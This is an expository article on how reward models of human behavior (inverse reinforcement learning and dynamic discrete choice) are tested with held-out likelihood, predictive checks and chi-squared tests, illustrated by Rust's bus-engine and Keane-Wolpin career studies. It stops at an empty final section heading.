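# Held-out likelihood and posterior predictive checks for reward models fitted to human behavior

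## What is fitted, and how predictive fit is measured

A reward model of human behavior treats a person's recorded choices as imperfect attempts to obtain some reward. The modeler specifies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and adds an account of how people plan and err. Together these give a probability for every action the person might take. Fitting infers the reward function from the recorded actions. Econometricians do this with dynamic discrete choice models, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they started independently and converged on very similar mathematics.

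Modelers infer a reward, rather than just summarizing behavior, partly to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so it is hard to predict the effect of a cut from past data alone. Economists used Danish car owners' behavior under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other taxes. The forecast is only as good as the inferred preferences, which can't be checked directly because there is no record of people's true preferences. Modelers can instead check whether the fitted model assigns high probability to choices that were not used to fit it, and whether behavior simulated from the model resembles real behavior.

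### States, actions and rewards

Most of these models describe the person's problem as a Markov decision process. For a driver crossing a town, the state $s$ is the junction she has reached, and the action $a$ is the road she takes out of it. The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$. It depends only on the present state and action, which is what makes the process "Markov". The reward $r(s,a)$ is what she gets from that step, usually negative here because driving takes time. A discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now.

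A sensible driver does not take the road with the best immediate reward if it leads into a jam. What matters is the long-run value of an action, written $Q$:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of being in the next state, which equals the largest $Q$ available there if the person acts optimally from then on. The definition is circular because values now depend on values later, but for $\beta$ below 1 it has exactly one solution, which we can find by repeated substitution.

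The reward itself could be a separate number for every state and action, which would leave far too much to estimate. The most common way round this, as Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012) note in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to build the reward as a weighted sum of features:

$$r(s,a) = \theta_1 f_1(s,a) + \theta_2 f_2(s,a) + \dots$$

If the driver's features are minutes and turns, with weights of −1 and −0.5, then each turn lowers her reward as much as half a minute does. Fitting the model means finding these two weights. The modeler chooses the features, so more data won't produce a weight for something nobody measured.

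### Softmax choice and its two readings

A perfect maximizer takes the same road every time she reaches the same junction. Real drivers vary, and a model of perfect maximization gives probability zero to the first departure from its predicted route. Something has to turn values into probabilities. The usual choice is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann choice:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{b}\exp\{Q(s,b)/\sigma\}}$$

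The temperature $\sigma$ sets how random the choices are. Suppose one of two roads is better by one unit of value. The driver takes the better road 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. The probability that she takes it approaches 100% as the temperature falls toward zero, and 50% as the temperature grows without limit. Econometricians call $\sigma$ the scale, while psychologists and roboticists often multiply values by an inverse temperature instead of dividing them by $\sigma$. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat that multiplier as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well.

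That description fits the first reading of the formula, in which the randomness is human error. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe softmax this way in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a beginner's guide for psychologists. In their description, a person chooses the most valuable option most often but makes occasional "mistakes", though they allow that some of these may be deliberate exploration.

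Econometricians read the formula differently. On their account the driver makes no mistakes at all, but she knows things the observer does not. One road has the sun in her eyes this morning; another passes a shop she needs. Add to each action's value a private term $\varepsilon(a)$ that only she sees, and let her take the action with the largest total $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. From outside, her choices look random. If the private terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale $\sigma$, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and the probability that the first of two roads wins comes out as

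$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\{-(Q_1-Q_2)/\sigma\}}$$

which is the softmax formula for two options. The same argument with more options gives the general rule. Other distributions are just as plausible. Normally distributed private terms, for instance, give no closed formula, and Rawat and Rust are frank that convenience of computation drives the Gumbel assumption. They say the same of the assumption that the private terms do not persist over time, which would fail for a driver with a standing dislike of one road.

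For a single choice, no data could separate the two readings. They do come apart when choices follow one another, because they imply different values for the future. Under the error reading, modelers commonly compute $V(s')$ as the largest $Q$ at the next state, as if all later choices will be perfect. An econometrician's driver knows that fresh private reasons will turn up at the next junction and that she will be free to act on them, so she values having options. Her $V(s')$ is

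$$V(s') = \sigma \log \sum_{b}\exp\{Q(s',b)/\sigma\}$$

Rawat and Rust call these the "hard" and the "soft" version. For example, with a temperature of 1 and no discounting, suppose the driver chooses between a road with no further turnings, worth 10.3, and a road with the same immediate reward that leads to a junction with two onward roads worth 10 each. The junction is worth 10 in the hard version, which gives a 43% probability that she heads for it, and 10.69 in the soft version, which gives 60%. Two studies that both report "a softmax model" can therefore be fitting different models. Ratia and colleagues use the hard version, as do Brown and colleagues. The econometric models use the soft one, and so does maximum causal entropy, a widely used method of inverse reinforcement learning in which the same equations come from choosing the most random behavior consistent with the data.

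If the scatter in the driver's choices is error, better advice could have improved them, but if it comes from private reasons, every choice was already the best one available to her.

Both share the restrictions of softmax choice, in which a better option is always more likely to be chosen than a worse one, and the odds between two options depend only on the values of those two. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people depart from the optimum systematically, because they react to how a choice is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. Softmax noise cannot represent any of this. A richer rationality model (the assumed link from reward to behavior) can represent some of it, for example by assuming that the person plans only a few steps ahead.

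### Why reward size and temperature cannot both be estimated

In the softmax formula, the values appear only divided by the temperature $\sigma$. Doubling every reward doubles every $Q$ (for the soft version too, provided the temperature also doubles). If the rewards and the temperature both double, $Q/\sigma$ stays the same, and so does every choice probability. A driver who cares a great deal about time and chooses sloppily is therefore indistinguishable from one who cares half as much and chooses with twice the precision.

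The modeler therefore has to fix either the temperature or the scale of the weights by convention. One convention sets the temperature to 1 and leaves the weights free. Ratia and colleagues instead require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and keep the temperature as a separate parameter. In principle, neither convention affects the fit as long as the other quantity stays free. Fixing both restricts the model, because it assumes in advance how consistent people are.

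If one driver's fitted weights are all twice another's, with the temperature set to 1 for both, the first driver may care more about the trip or may only be more consistent. The ratio between two weights is safer to interpret because it doesn't depend on the temperature. If one turn counts as much as half a minute of travel, it does so at any temperature. The absolute level of the values can't be estimated either. The log odds between two actions equal the difference in their values divided by the temperature $\sigma$, so adding a constant to every value in a state doesn't change the choice probabilities there.

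### Scoring predictions on choices the model has not seen

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that the model with those weights assigns to the recorded choices. For a demonstration, which is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, it is the product of the probabilities of each action taken. A fuller version also includes the probability of where each action led, but that part tests the model of the world more than the reward. Maximum likelihood fitting searches for the weights that make this product largest. With the methods above, each trial set of weights requires solving the planning problem again. Bayesian fitting returns a distribution over plausible weights, called the posterior.

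A model's high likelihood on the data used for fitting is weak evidence that it will predict new data well, because a flexible enough model can fit the noise in its sample. *Chapter 16 Cross-validation*, from a statistics textbook, describes the standard precaution of fitting the model to a large part of the data, the training set, and scoring its predictions on the rest, the held-out set. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts held out until every observation has been held out. The common ten-fold version splits the data into ten parts and fits the model ten times. The choice between holding out single decisions, whole trips or whole people matters because each tests a different kind of generalization. Information criteria are shortcuts that estimate the held-out score from a single fit.

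Suppose a held-out trip contains three decisions, each between two roads, and the fitted model gives the roads actually taken probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. The probability of the whole trip is their product, 0.378. Products of many probabilities shrink quickly to nothing, so people report the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln 0.7 + \ln 0.6 + \ln 0.9 = -0.36 - 0.51 - 0.11 \approx -0.97$$

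The trip scores −0.97 nats (units of natural-log probability), or −0.32 per decision. A score of zero would mean the model predicted every choice correctly and with certainty. Guessing evenly between the two roads scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ per decision, so the model's loss is about half that of guessing. A score of −0.32 per decision corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.72 on the road taken.

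Uniform guessing can be too easy a baseline. Wilson and Collins include among their candidate models a participant who presses buttons at random but with a bias toward one of them. If people take the main road 80% of the time, a model that gives it a probability of 0.8 at every junction, without using rewards or destinations, scores −0.50. A reward model that scores −0.49 would easily beat uniform guessing, but we would learn almost nothing from its fit because it improves on the biased model by only 0.01.

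Percent correct discards most of what a probabilistic model predicts. A model that gives 0.51 to every road taken and one that gives 0.99 are both 100% correct, but their log scores are −0.67 and −0.01. Percent correct also fails to penalize overconfidence. Suppose a driver turns left 70% of the time at a certain junction, and three models predict left with probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. All three are right 70% of the time, but their average log scores are −0.61, −0.76 and −1.39. Only the first does better than predicting left with probability 0.5, which scores −0.69. In general, the average log score is highest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. This property is useful for a softmax model whose temperature is being estimated. However, the log score is sensitive to rare events, and a single held-out action to which the model gave probability zero makes the total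 minus infinity.

The example also shows that zero is not a realistic target. Someone who knew everything about this driver except what she would choose that day would still score −0.61 at that junction. The inconsistency of people's choices limits how well any model can score.

Scores are comparable only between models that predict the same outcomes from the same information. As one contributor notes in *Comparing different likelihoods with loo-cv*, a discussion on the forum for the statistics software Stan, models with different parameters, and different numbers of them, can be compared if they model the same data. A reward model can therefore be compared with a direct behavior model, which predicts actions from situations without positing any reward. The outcomes must match because a score of −0.32 per decision is modest when the choice is between two roads but would be remarkable if it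 were between twenty. The information must match too. If one model is given the morning's traffic reports and the other only a map, the gap between their scores partly reflects the value of the reports.

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the model gives a probability density, which can exceed one and whose size depends on the unit. Switching from degrees to radians raises the log score by about 4 nats per observation, even though the model is the same. Another Stan discussion, *Comparing a poisson model to a betabinomial model using loo-cv*, gives the rule that probabilities should never be compared with densities.

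### Checking simulated behavior against real behavior

A held-out score ranks models, but the top-ranked model may still be poor. Brathwaite (2018), in *Check yourself before you wreck yourself*, complains that researchers mostly test choice models against each other, so a model can pass simply because its rival was worse. He proposes a four-step predictive check that compares a single model directly with the data.

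1. Draw a set of parameters from those the fit leaves plausible. A Bayesian draws from the posterior. Others draw from an approximation to how the estimates would vary from sample to sample.
2. Simulate a choice for every decision in the dataset, using the probabilities those parameters imply.
3. Compute a statistic on the simulated data, for example the share of trips that use the motorway.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the spread of simulated values with the value in the real data.

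If 30% of real trips use the motorway but the share is between 40% and 45% in nearly all the simulations, the model is wrong about motorways, however well it ranks. The modeler has to choose the statistic, and a check can only find faults that affect that statistic. Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025), in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, describe a version that needs no behavioral data, in which the modeler simulates from the assumptions before fitting and checks whether the statistic falls in a range that experts find plausible.

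In Brathwaite's main case, checks on specific statistics revealed errors that a check on the log-likelihood missed. He reanalyzed a well-known survey in which 4,654 households each picked one of six hypothetical vehicles, differing in fuel, body type, price and running cost. The original model was a softmax over weighted features with 21 coefficients, and it did not need long-run values because this is a one-step problem. One statistic was the number of households choosing a regular car that cost two cents a mile to run. The real number was 835, and 96% of the simulated datasets had fewer. Other checks showed that the model misrepresented how price relative to income affected the choice of a sports utility vehicle. When Brathwaite used the log-likelihood itself as the statistic, however, the real value was almost exactly in the middle of the simulated ones. This is expected, since fitting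 had already maximized the likelihood.

He then let the effect of price bend at one point and let several effects differ by body and fuel type, which raised the number of coefficients to 89. The checks improved clearly. On a plot of price against the choice of a sports utility vehicle, two points fell outside the model's predicted band, down from seven, and the 96% figure fell to 86%. The ten-fold held-out log-likelihood rose only from −741.2 to −739.7, a gain of roughly 0.003 nats per choice with about 465 households in each fold. A log score averages over all choices, so a fault confined to certain vehicles at certain prices has little effect on it, and estimation noise from the 68 extra coefficients offsets some of the gain.

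Some of the improvement in the checks was to be expected, because Brathwaite chose the new terms after seeing which checks had failed and reran the checks on the same households. Still, the choice of model mattered in practice, because the two models gave different forecasts for a 20% rise in the price of large gasoline cars. The preferred model from the original study, a more elaborate relative of softmax, predicted that large gasoline trucks would gain the most, at about 8%. Brathwaite's expanded model predicted that small electric vans and compact natural-gas station wagons would gain the most, at about 3% each. The survey data cannot show which forecast is right.

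Psychologists see the same pattern in laboratory tasks. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* studied people making two-stage choices for reward. The model that performed best in its model comparison correctly predicted a median of about 76% of first-stage choices. Data simulated from that model largely reproduced how people switched after different outcomes, but people repeated their previous choice more often than the simulations did.

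Researchers disagree about what to do when a model fails a check. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* treats failure to produce an effect of interest as possible grounds for rejecting the model, or at least the mechanism in question. Brathwaite advises against using checks to accept or reject models, arguing that every model is false and that the useful question is where and by how much. He compares checks to a thermometer, which detects a fever but doesn't identify the disease. How much a failure counts against a model depends largely on whether the model was proposed to explain the missing effect. Held-out scoring can also detect misspecification in a single model, which Vehtari (2020) lists among the uses of cross-validation in *Cross-validation FAQ*.

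An ordinary posterior predictive check compares simulations with the same data used to fit the model, so it tends to make the model look better than it is. Held-out scoring avoids this problem. *Goodness-of-Fit Checks for Joint Models* (2026), which covers medical-style data on repeated measurements and the timing of events, recommends simulating data for people left out of the fit and comparing the simulations with those people's actual data. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) calls this a holdout predictive check and reports that it is calibrated under standard conditions, meaning that a correct model will look surprising at the 5% level about 5% of the time.

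The fitted parameters remain in some doubt even when a model predicts fresh data well. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to fitting models by simulation, gives the extreme example of a faulty procedure that returns only the best-fitting set of parameters, with no uncertainty around it. Such a procedure might pass a predictive check perfectly because its simulations would look right, even though its stated confidence in the parameters would be badly wrong.

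## Bus engines and careers: how econometricians test fitted preferences

Econometricians began inferring rewards from sequences of real decisions in the 1980s, over a decade before computer scientists did. Two of their best-known studies, one of a single bus manager and one of more than a thousand young men, show how they test the models they fit this way.

### When to replace a bus engine

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied Harold Zurcher, the head of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to 104 of the newer buses, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions to keep or replace an engine, only 60 of which were replacements.

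In the model, replacing an engine costs a fixed amount $RC$, and keeping it costs $c(x)$ that month, where $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement. This running cost includes maintenance and the passengers' goodwill that the company loses when a bus breaks down. Rust had no maintenance bills or breakdown records, so he could infer only the sum of the two from Zurcher's choices.

If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would be to replace every engine at the same mileage. In fact the mileage at replacement varied from about 82,000 to 387,000. Rust therefore gave Zurcher private reasons of the kind that lead to softmax choice, such as a driver's report that a bus was running well, or a shop with no free service bay. With the temperature set to 1, the log odds of replacing an engine are

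$$\log\frac{P(\text{replace}\mid x)}{P(\text{keep}\mid x)} = c(x) - RC + \beta\,[W(0)-W(x)]$$

Here $W(x)$ is the expected value of everything from next month on if Zurcher keeps an engine with mileage $x$, and $W(0)$ is the same for a new engine. A myopic manager has a discount factor $\beta$ of zero, so the last term vanishes and he compares only this month's running cost with the price of an engine. A manager who looks ahead also counts the later savings from a new engine, so he may replace the old one long before one month's running cost approaches that price.

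Rust divided mileage into 90 bands of 5,000 miles and fitted the costs with what he called a nested fixed-point algorithm. An outer loop searches for the cost parameters with the highest likelihood. For each set of parameters it tries, an inner loop solves for the long-run value of every mileage band. With data on the whole fleet, each round took about four minutes on an IBM PC.

Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, proved that this method and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of features. In both, the search stops when the expected total of each feature under the model equals its total in the demonstrations. So if "engine replaced" is one of the features, the fitted model will get the number of replacements about right even if it is badly wrong about why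 they happen. A useful predictive check needs a statistic that the fitting did not already match.

### Did the manager look ahead?

Rust compared a myopic manager with one whose monthly discount factor was 0.9999. When running cost rises linearly with mileage, Zurcher's decisions have a log-likelihood of −300.3 under the forward-looking model and −306.6 under the myopic one. A rule that ignores mileage and gives every engine the same 0.74% chance of replacement each month would score about −354.5. Most of the predictive gain comes from knowing the mileage, and looking ahead adds 6.4 nats over 8,156 decisions.

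Rust used a likelihood-ratio test to judge whether chance could produce a gap of that size. The test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the simpler model is true, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each restriction it imposes. The only restriction here is that $\beta$ equals zero, so the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples. Rust's value was 12.8, which chance would produce about once in 3,000 samples. (The published table prints a probability ten times larger, apparently a misprint.) Rust set $\beta$, the discount factor, at 0.9999 instead of estimating it, but 0.98 and 0.999999 gave almost the same likelihood.

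The evidence is weaker when the buses are split by age. The statistic was 4.8 for the 67 newest buses and 3.7, just short of the 5% threshold, for the other 37. Rust also rejected the pooled model, which gave the strongest evidence, because the two groups differed in their costs and mileage patterns.

Rust's results have held up in replication. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, resolved some discrepancies in how Rust and later users had processed the data, then repeated all twelve sets of estimates and all six myopia tests. The estimates and log-likelihoods changed modestly, and according to Ferrall's replication archive, the p-values stayed essentially the same.

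A more serious difficulty is that the result depends on the assumed shape of the running cost. Rust tried several shapes, with these log-likelihoods for the pooled buses:

| Running cost as a function of mileage | Forward-looking | Myopic | Advantage of looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | −305.6 | −325.7 | 20.1 |
| Linear | −300.3 | −306.6 | 6.4 |
| Square root | −299.3 | −302.7 | 3.4 |
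| Quadratic | −297.9 | −299.3 | 1.4 |
| Cubic | −296.5 | −296.4 | −0.1 |
| Any function | −261.6 | −261.6 | 0.0 |

As the cost function becomes more flexible, the forward-looking model loses its advantage in fit. A myopic model with cubic costs fits 3.8 nats better than a forward-looking model with linear costs, but it has two more parameters. The Akaike information criterion subtracts one nat per parameter, which would leave the myopic cubic model ahead by about 1.8 nats.

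The formula for the log odds shows why this happens. With enough data, the modeler knows the log odds at every mileage. If $\beta$ is zero, setting $c(x)$ equal to $RC$ plus the observed log odds reproduces the behavior exactly. For any other $\beta$, a different cost curve offsets the added term and fits equally well. A manager who replaces engines at around 250,000 miles may be short-sighted and face steeply rising costs, or far-sighted and face gently rising ones. Unless the modeler restricts the cost function, they can't tell the two apart from Zurcher's choices, however many buses he manages.

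Rust recognized this in a footnote. Rawat and Rust credit the general result, that choices alone do not determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together, to several papers, including one from 2002 by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. In an extreme example they give, the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. This "reward" fits perfectly at every discount factor, because it makes every situation worth zero, so the future drops out of the calculation. It only redescribes the behavior, but no score based on the same kind of choices would count against it.

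So the case against a myopic Zurcher rests largely on outside knowledge. Choices alone don't determine the dollar scale of the costs, but replacing an engine on the newer buses cost $9,499 on average, and that figure sets the scale. The forward-looking model then implies that the monthly running cost rises by about $3.75 for every 5,000 miles, so a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs $225 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine. The myopic model implies a rise of roughly $126 for every 5,000 miles, or about $7,500 a month at 300,000 miles. Rust called this increase implausibly large, and it is hard to disagree, since nobody would keep running a bus that cost most of the price of a new engine every month.

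The inferred costs may also explain why Zurcher replaced engines on the 1979 buses about 57,600 miles earlier than on the 1975 buses, although each replacement cost about 25% more. According to the model, he believed that running costs rose more than twice as fast on the newer buses. This explanation is reasonable, but Rust inferred it from the same early replacements that it explains, and testing it would have required separate evidence, such as maintenance bills.

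### Comparing replacement rates by mileage

Rust also plotted the observed monthly replacement rate at each mileage alongside each model's prediction. The forward-looking model with linear costs predicts a rate that rises gently and levels off at about 7% by 450,000 miles. The myopic model predicts a rate above 20% at that mileage, a difference large enough that it should be easy to check.

Almost all the observations come from engines with low mileage, and very few from engines with more than 300,000 miles. In the highest mileage bands, the observed replacement rate jumps between 0 and 100%, depending on what Zurcher did with a single bus. Rust warned against using the observed curve to choose between the models at those mileages. The log-likelihoods of the quadratic and cubic cost functions differ by less than 1.5, even though one implies that replacement becomes less likely after 350,000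 miles and the other that it becomes much more likely after 300,000.

Rust settled the matter partly by showing the candidate curves to Zurcher, who picked those that level off at 7 or 8%. Rust adopted the linear and square-root costs, which produce such curves. Modelers can rarely consult the person they model, and Zurcher's answer is useful evidence, though people don't always describe their own decision rules accurately.

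A formal test of the cost function was less informative than it seems, because it tested against every possible alternative and so had little power against any particular one. Rust compared each shape with an unrestricted cost function, which has a separate cost for every mileage band, and could not reject any of them even with 8,156 observations. But there were only 60 replacements across the 90 bands. Adding about 90 parameters raises twice the log-likelihood by about 90 on average, even when they are all unnecessary. The actual increase was 77 over the forward-looking linear model and 90 over the myopic linear model, so this test gives no reason to reject myopia either, even though a direct comparison of the two linear models rejected it strongly.

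For the 1975 buses, Rust also compared the model's predicted mean mileage at replacement, 287,892, with the actual mean, 257,336. Rust described the difference as within half a standard deviation, but that standard deviation measures how much individual engines vary. The average of 33 replacements varies much less, with a standard error of about 11,400 miles, so the prediction was off by 2.7 standard errors. Part of the gap is an artifact, because the observed mean leaves out five buses that had run an average of 337,000 miles without a replacement when the records ended. Counting them at their final mileage would raise the observed mean to about 268,000.

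The model failed most clearly on another check. It assumes that Zurcher's private reasons are independent from month to month, so once the mileage is known, last month's decision should not help predict this month's. Rust added last month's decision to the model and found that it did help for the newest buses and for the pooled sample, though not clearly for the 1975 buses. He suspected that the model ignored lasting differences between individual buses.

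### Schooling and work from 16 to 26

Differences between individuals matter far more in Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin's 1997 study, *The Career Decisions of Young Men*. In lecture slides with the same title, Heckman (2021) describes the approach as imposing the restrictions of economic theory and investigating whether the model can still fit the data. Keane and Wolpin used a US survey that had interviewed the same people every year since 1979. They followed the choices of 1,373 white men from age 16 to as late as 26. Each year a man attended school, worked in a white-collar job, worked in a blue-collar job, served in the military, or stayed at home.

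In the basic model, a man picks the option with the best long-run value, knowing that schooling and experience raise his later wages. The effect of experience differs by occupation. School costs tuition but may be enjoyable, and staying at home also has value. The reward is mostly money and the survey recorded wages, so Keane and Wolpin, unlike Rust, could check the rewards they inferred for work against what the men earned.

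The basic model reproduced the broad movement from school into work but did not match the numbers. In particular, real men stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next more often than simulated men did. Keane and Wolpin then added costs of entering an occupation and of returning to school, a loss of skill during time away from work, a personal value from earning a diploma, and likes and dislikes of jobs apart from the pay. They judged that the extended model did an excellent job of fitting both choices and wages.

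The extended model also relied on unobserved types. Keane and Wolpin supposed that there were four kinds of men, who differed at 16 in their skills and in how much they valued school and home. The survey does not reveal anyone's type. The model therefore computes the probability of a man's whole history for each type and averages these, weighting by how common the types are:

$$P(\text{history}) = \sum_{k} w_k \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{type } k)$$

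The shares $w_k$ are estimated along with the model's other parameters. A man's type at 16 accounted for about 90% of the variation in expected lifetime utility, so what happened to him afterwards accounted for little of it.

### Were the additions explanations or repairs?

Entry costs and differences between types of people can both keep people in the same occupation. Suppose half the men in an invented population choose blue-collar work with probability 0.9 every year and the other half with probability 0.1. Half of all the men are then in blue-collar work in any year, and 82% of those will be there again the next year, even though there is no switching cost. A model with identical men and a suitable switching cost could produce the same 82%. The two models would fit year-to-year transitions equally well, but they would imply different preferences and different benefits from helping the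 men change jobs.

Longer histories can separate the two mechanisms. In the invented population, a man who has spent two years in blue-collar work is more likely to be the blue-collar type, and the chance that he stays rises to 89%. If the persistence came only from a cost of leaving last year's job, that chance would still be 82%. So a modeler who includes both mechanisms should check sequences of three or more years, as well as the shares in each option and the transitions between options.

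We can judge the other additions the same way: an addition explains something if it has consequences beyond the pattern that prompted it. Loss of skill during time away from work meets this test fairly well, because it also implies lower wages after a gap, and the survey recorded wages. The personal value of a diploma meets it less well, because we can observe it only through students' tendency to stay until graduation, which is the pattern it was added to fit. Unobserved types fall in between. The model infers them from the choices they help to explain, but it is constrained because it has only four types to account for schooling, occupations and wages over a whole decade.

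Keane and Wolpin also simulated the men's working lives beyond age 26 and judged the forecasts reasonable. This is better evidence than another match to the years they fitted, because they had not used data from later ages to fit the model.

### What a chi-squared test can show

To measure fit, Keane and Wolpin compared the predicted and observed shares of men in each option at each age, using chi-squared tests. If $n$ men are observed at some age, $N_k$ of them choose option $k$, and the model predicts a share $p_k$, the statistic is

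$$X^2 = \sum_k \frac{(N_k - n p_k)^2}{n p_k}$$

Suppose a model predicts that 400 of 1,000 men will be in school and 300 in blue-collar work, while the true numbers are 365 and 335. Its predictions for the other three options match exactly. The statistic is $35^2/400 + 35^2/300 \approx 7.1$. With five options there are four degrees of freedom, since the last share follows from the others. The model passes because 7.1 is below 9.49, the value that a correct model would exceed in only 5% of samples.

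That threshold assumes that the modeler fixed the predictions before seeing the data. Fitting the model to the same men pulls the predicted shares toward the observed ones, so the statistic comes out too small. A model with four free parameters could even match all five shares exactly and score zero whatever the men did. If the modeler had fitted two parameters to these counts, the correct test would have two degrees of freedom, the threshold would fall to 5.99, and the model in the example would fail.

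The correction is harder in a career model, where the parameters are estimated from individual histories and wages at all ages together. In textbook cases of this kind, the correct threshold lies between the two simple answers, and the modeler has to calculate it from how the estimates vary. The uncorrected test rejects too rarely, so a rejection is still informative, but a pass is weaker evidence of a good fit than it looks. Tests at successive ages are also not independent, because they involve mostly the same men.

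Large samples create the opposite problem. In the example, the prediction is wrong by 3.5 percentage points for two of the options. With the same shares, the statistic would be 0.7 for 100 men and 71 for 10,000. No model of human behavior is exactly right, so with a large enough sample the test will reject every model, including those close enough for any practical purpose. The size of the error in percentage points is often more useful than whether the test rejects the model. The relevant sample size can also be much smaller than the number of observations, since Rust's 8,156 observations include only 60 replacements.

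The shares at each age also don't show which men are in them. If half the men do blue-collar work every year, the test gives the same result whether they are always the same men or the two halves swap every year, though the two cases would imply very different rewards.

### Whether to hold data out

Neither study set aside a random part of its sample for testing. Many economists would defend this, and Wolpin later examined the question with Frank Schorfheide in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (2013), which starts from the position that holding data out is a mistake for an ideal Bayesian. An ideal Bayesian gives each model a prior probability and updates it by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigned to the data before any fitting, averaged over its prior for the parameters. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is then the average of the models'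 forecasts, weighted by their updated probabilities. Ignoring half of the data generally produces a different forecast, which has a higher expected squared error.

Scoring a model by its marginal likelihood resembles held-out scoring. The marginal likelihood equals the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each factor is a prediction of an observation that the model has not yet used, so the marginal likelihood already penalizes a model for its flexibility.

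The argument assumes, however, that the modeler wrote down the model and the prior before looking at the data. In practice modelers fit a model, see where it fails, and change it, as Keane and Wolpin did when the basic model fell short. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2012), in *On the Use of Holdout Samples for Model Selection*, argue that changes inspired by the data are likely to exaggerate a model's fit. Penalties for the number of parameters do not solve this, because they count only the parameters in the final version and ignore the versions the modeler tried and dropped.

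The 2013 paper treats this as a problem of incentives. A policy maker has run an experiment in which some families received a subsidy, all at the same rate, for sending their children to school, and wants to predict the effects of other rates. Two modelers offer to extrapolate, and the policy maker rewards them for good fit. Modelers who can see all the data have a reason to adjust their models to raise the reported marginal likelihood. If the policy maker instead withholds some data and scores their predictions of it with the log score, each does best by reporting honest beliefs.

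The policy maker learns less from predictions of part of the data than from an honest analysis of all of it. In a numerical example, holding data out still beat giving the modelers everything. The best results came from withholding half the sample and showing the modelers either only the subsidized families or only the unsubsidized ones. The example uses two very simple linear models, so one half is not a general recommendation. The reasoning about incentives applies more widely, including to a single researcher who misleads only herself. But holding data out works only if the modeler never sees the withheld data or the model's score on them before the model is final. Once a modeler revises the model in response to the held-out score, those data have become part of the fitting.

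Many researchers still don't do this, partly because holding data out leaves a smaller sample for estimation. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, which discusses a more recent paper by Petra Todd and Wolpin, the smaller sample means that researchers can estimate fewer parameters, and with more uncertainty. This matters a great deal when there are only 60 replacements to learn from.

Withholding a random half of the sample mainly tests whether the model has fitted noise, because the two halves resemble each other. Keane and Wolpin (2007), in *Exploring the usefulness of a nonrandom holdout sample for model validation*, wanted to forecast the effects of large changes in people's circumstances, so they proposed validating a model on a sample chosen to differ from the one used to fit it.

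*The Sense and Non-Sense of Holdout Sample Validation*, a paper on market research, gives a stronger reason to be careful with random holdouts. If an ice-cream seller raises prices on hot days and a model leaves out the weather, a simple regression gives a badly biased estimate of how price affects demand, because high prices coincide with high sales. The biased estimate predicts sales on other days from the same summer better than the true effect would, since high prices on those days also indicate heat. The paper shows that held-out scoring favors biased estimates when the held-out sample shares such a hidden influence with the estimation sample. Similarly, a wrong weight in a reward model may earn a better score because it stands in for something the modeler did not measure.

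### Current practice

Current methods still resemble those of the 1980s and 1990s. According to Rawat and Rust, most econometricians still fit these models by some form of maximum likelihood and often treat the discount factor as known. Some newer results show that data can determine the discount factor under suitable restrictions on the reward, or when the modeler observes experts with different planning horizons. Researchers also usually assume that people's beliefs about what will happen next match the real frequencies.

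The biggest change has been in the size of the models. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of readers of serialized fiction who decide after each chapter whether to go on. A neural network computes the reward from the chapter's text, and the model allows for unobserved differences between readers. A model this flexible can easily match the choices it was fitted to, so matching them is a weak test. Rawat and Rust cite this study and an earlier one by Todd and Wolpin for a harder test. In each, a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behavior would change.

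Even a model this flexible needs a fixed reference point for measuring rewards. Lee and colleagues assume that a reader who stops gets a reward of exactly zero from then on, which lets them separate enjoyment of the current chapter from anticipation of later ones. Rawat and Rust warn that such assumptions are far from harmless. If the assumed value is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even when the model fits the observed choices perfectly.

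## Drivers' routes: comparing features and choice rules on unseen trips

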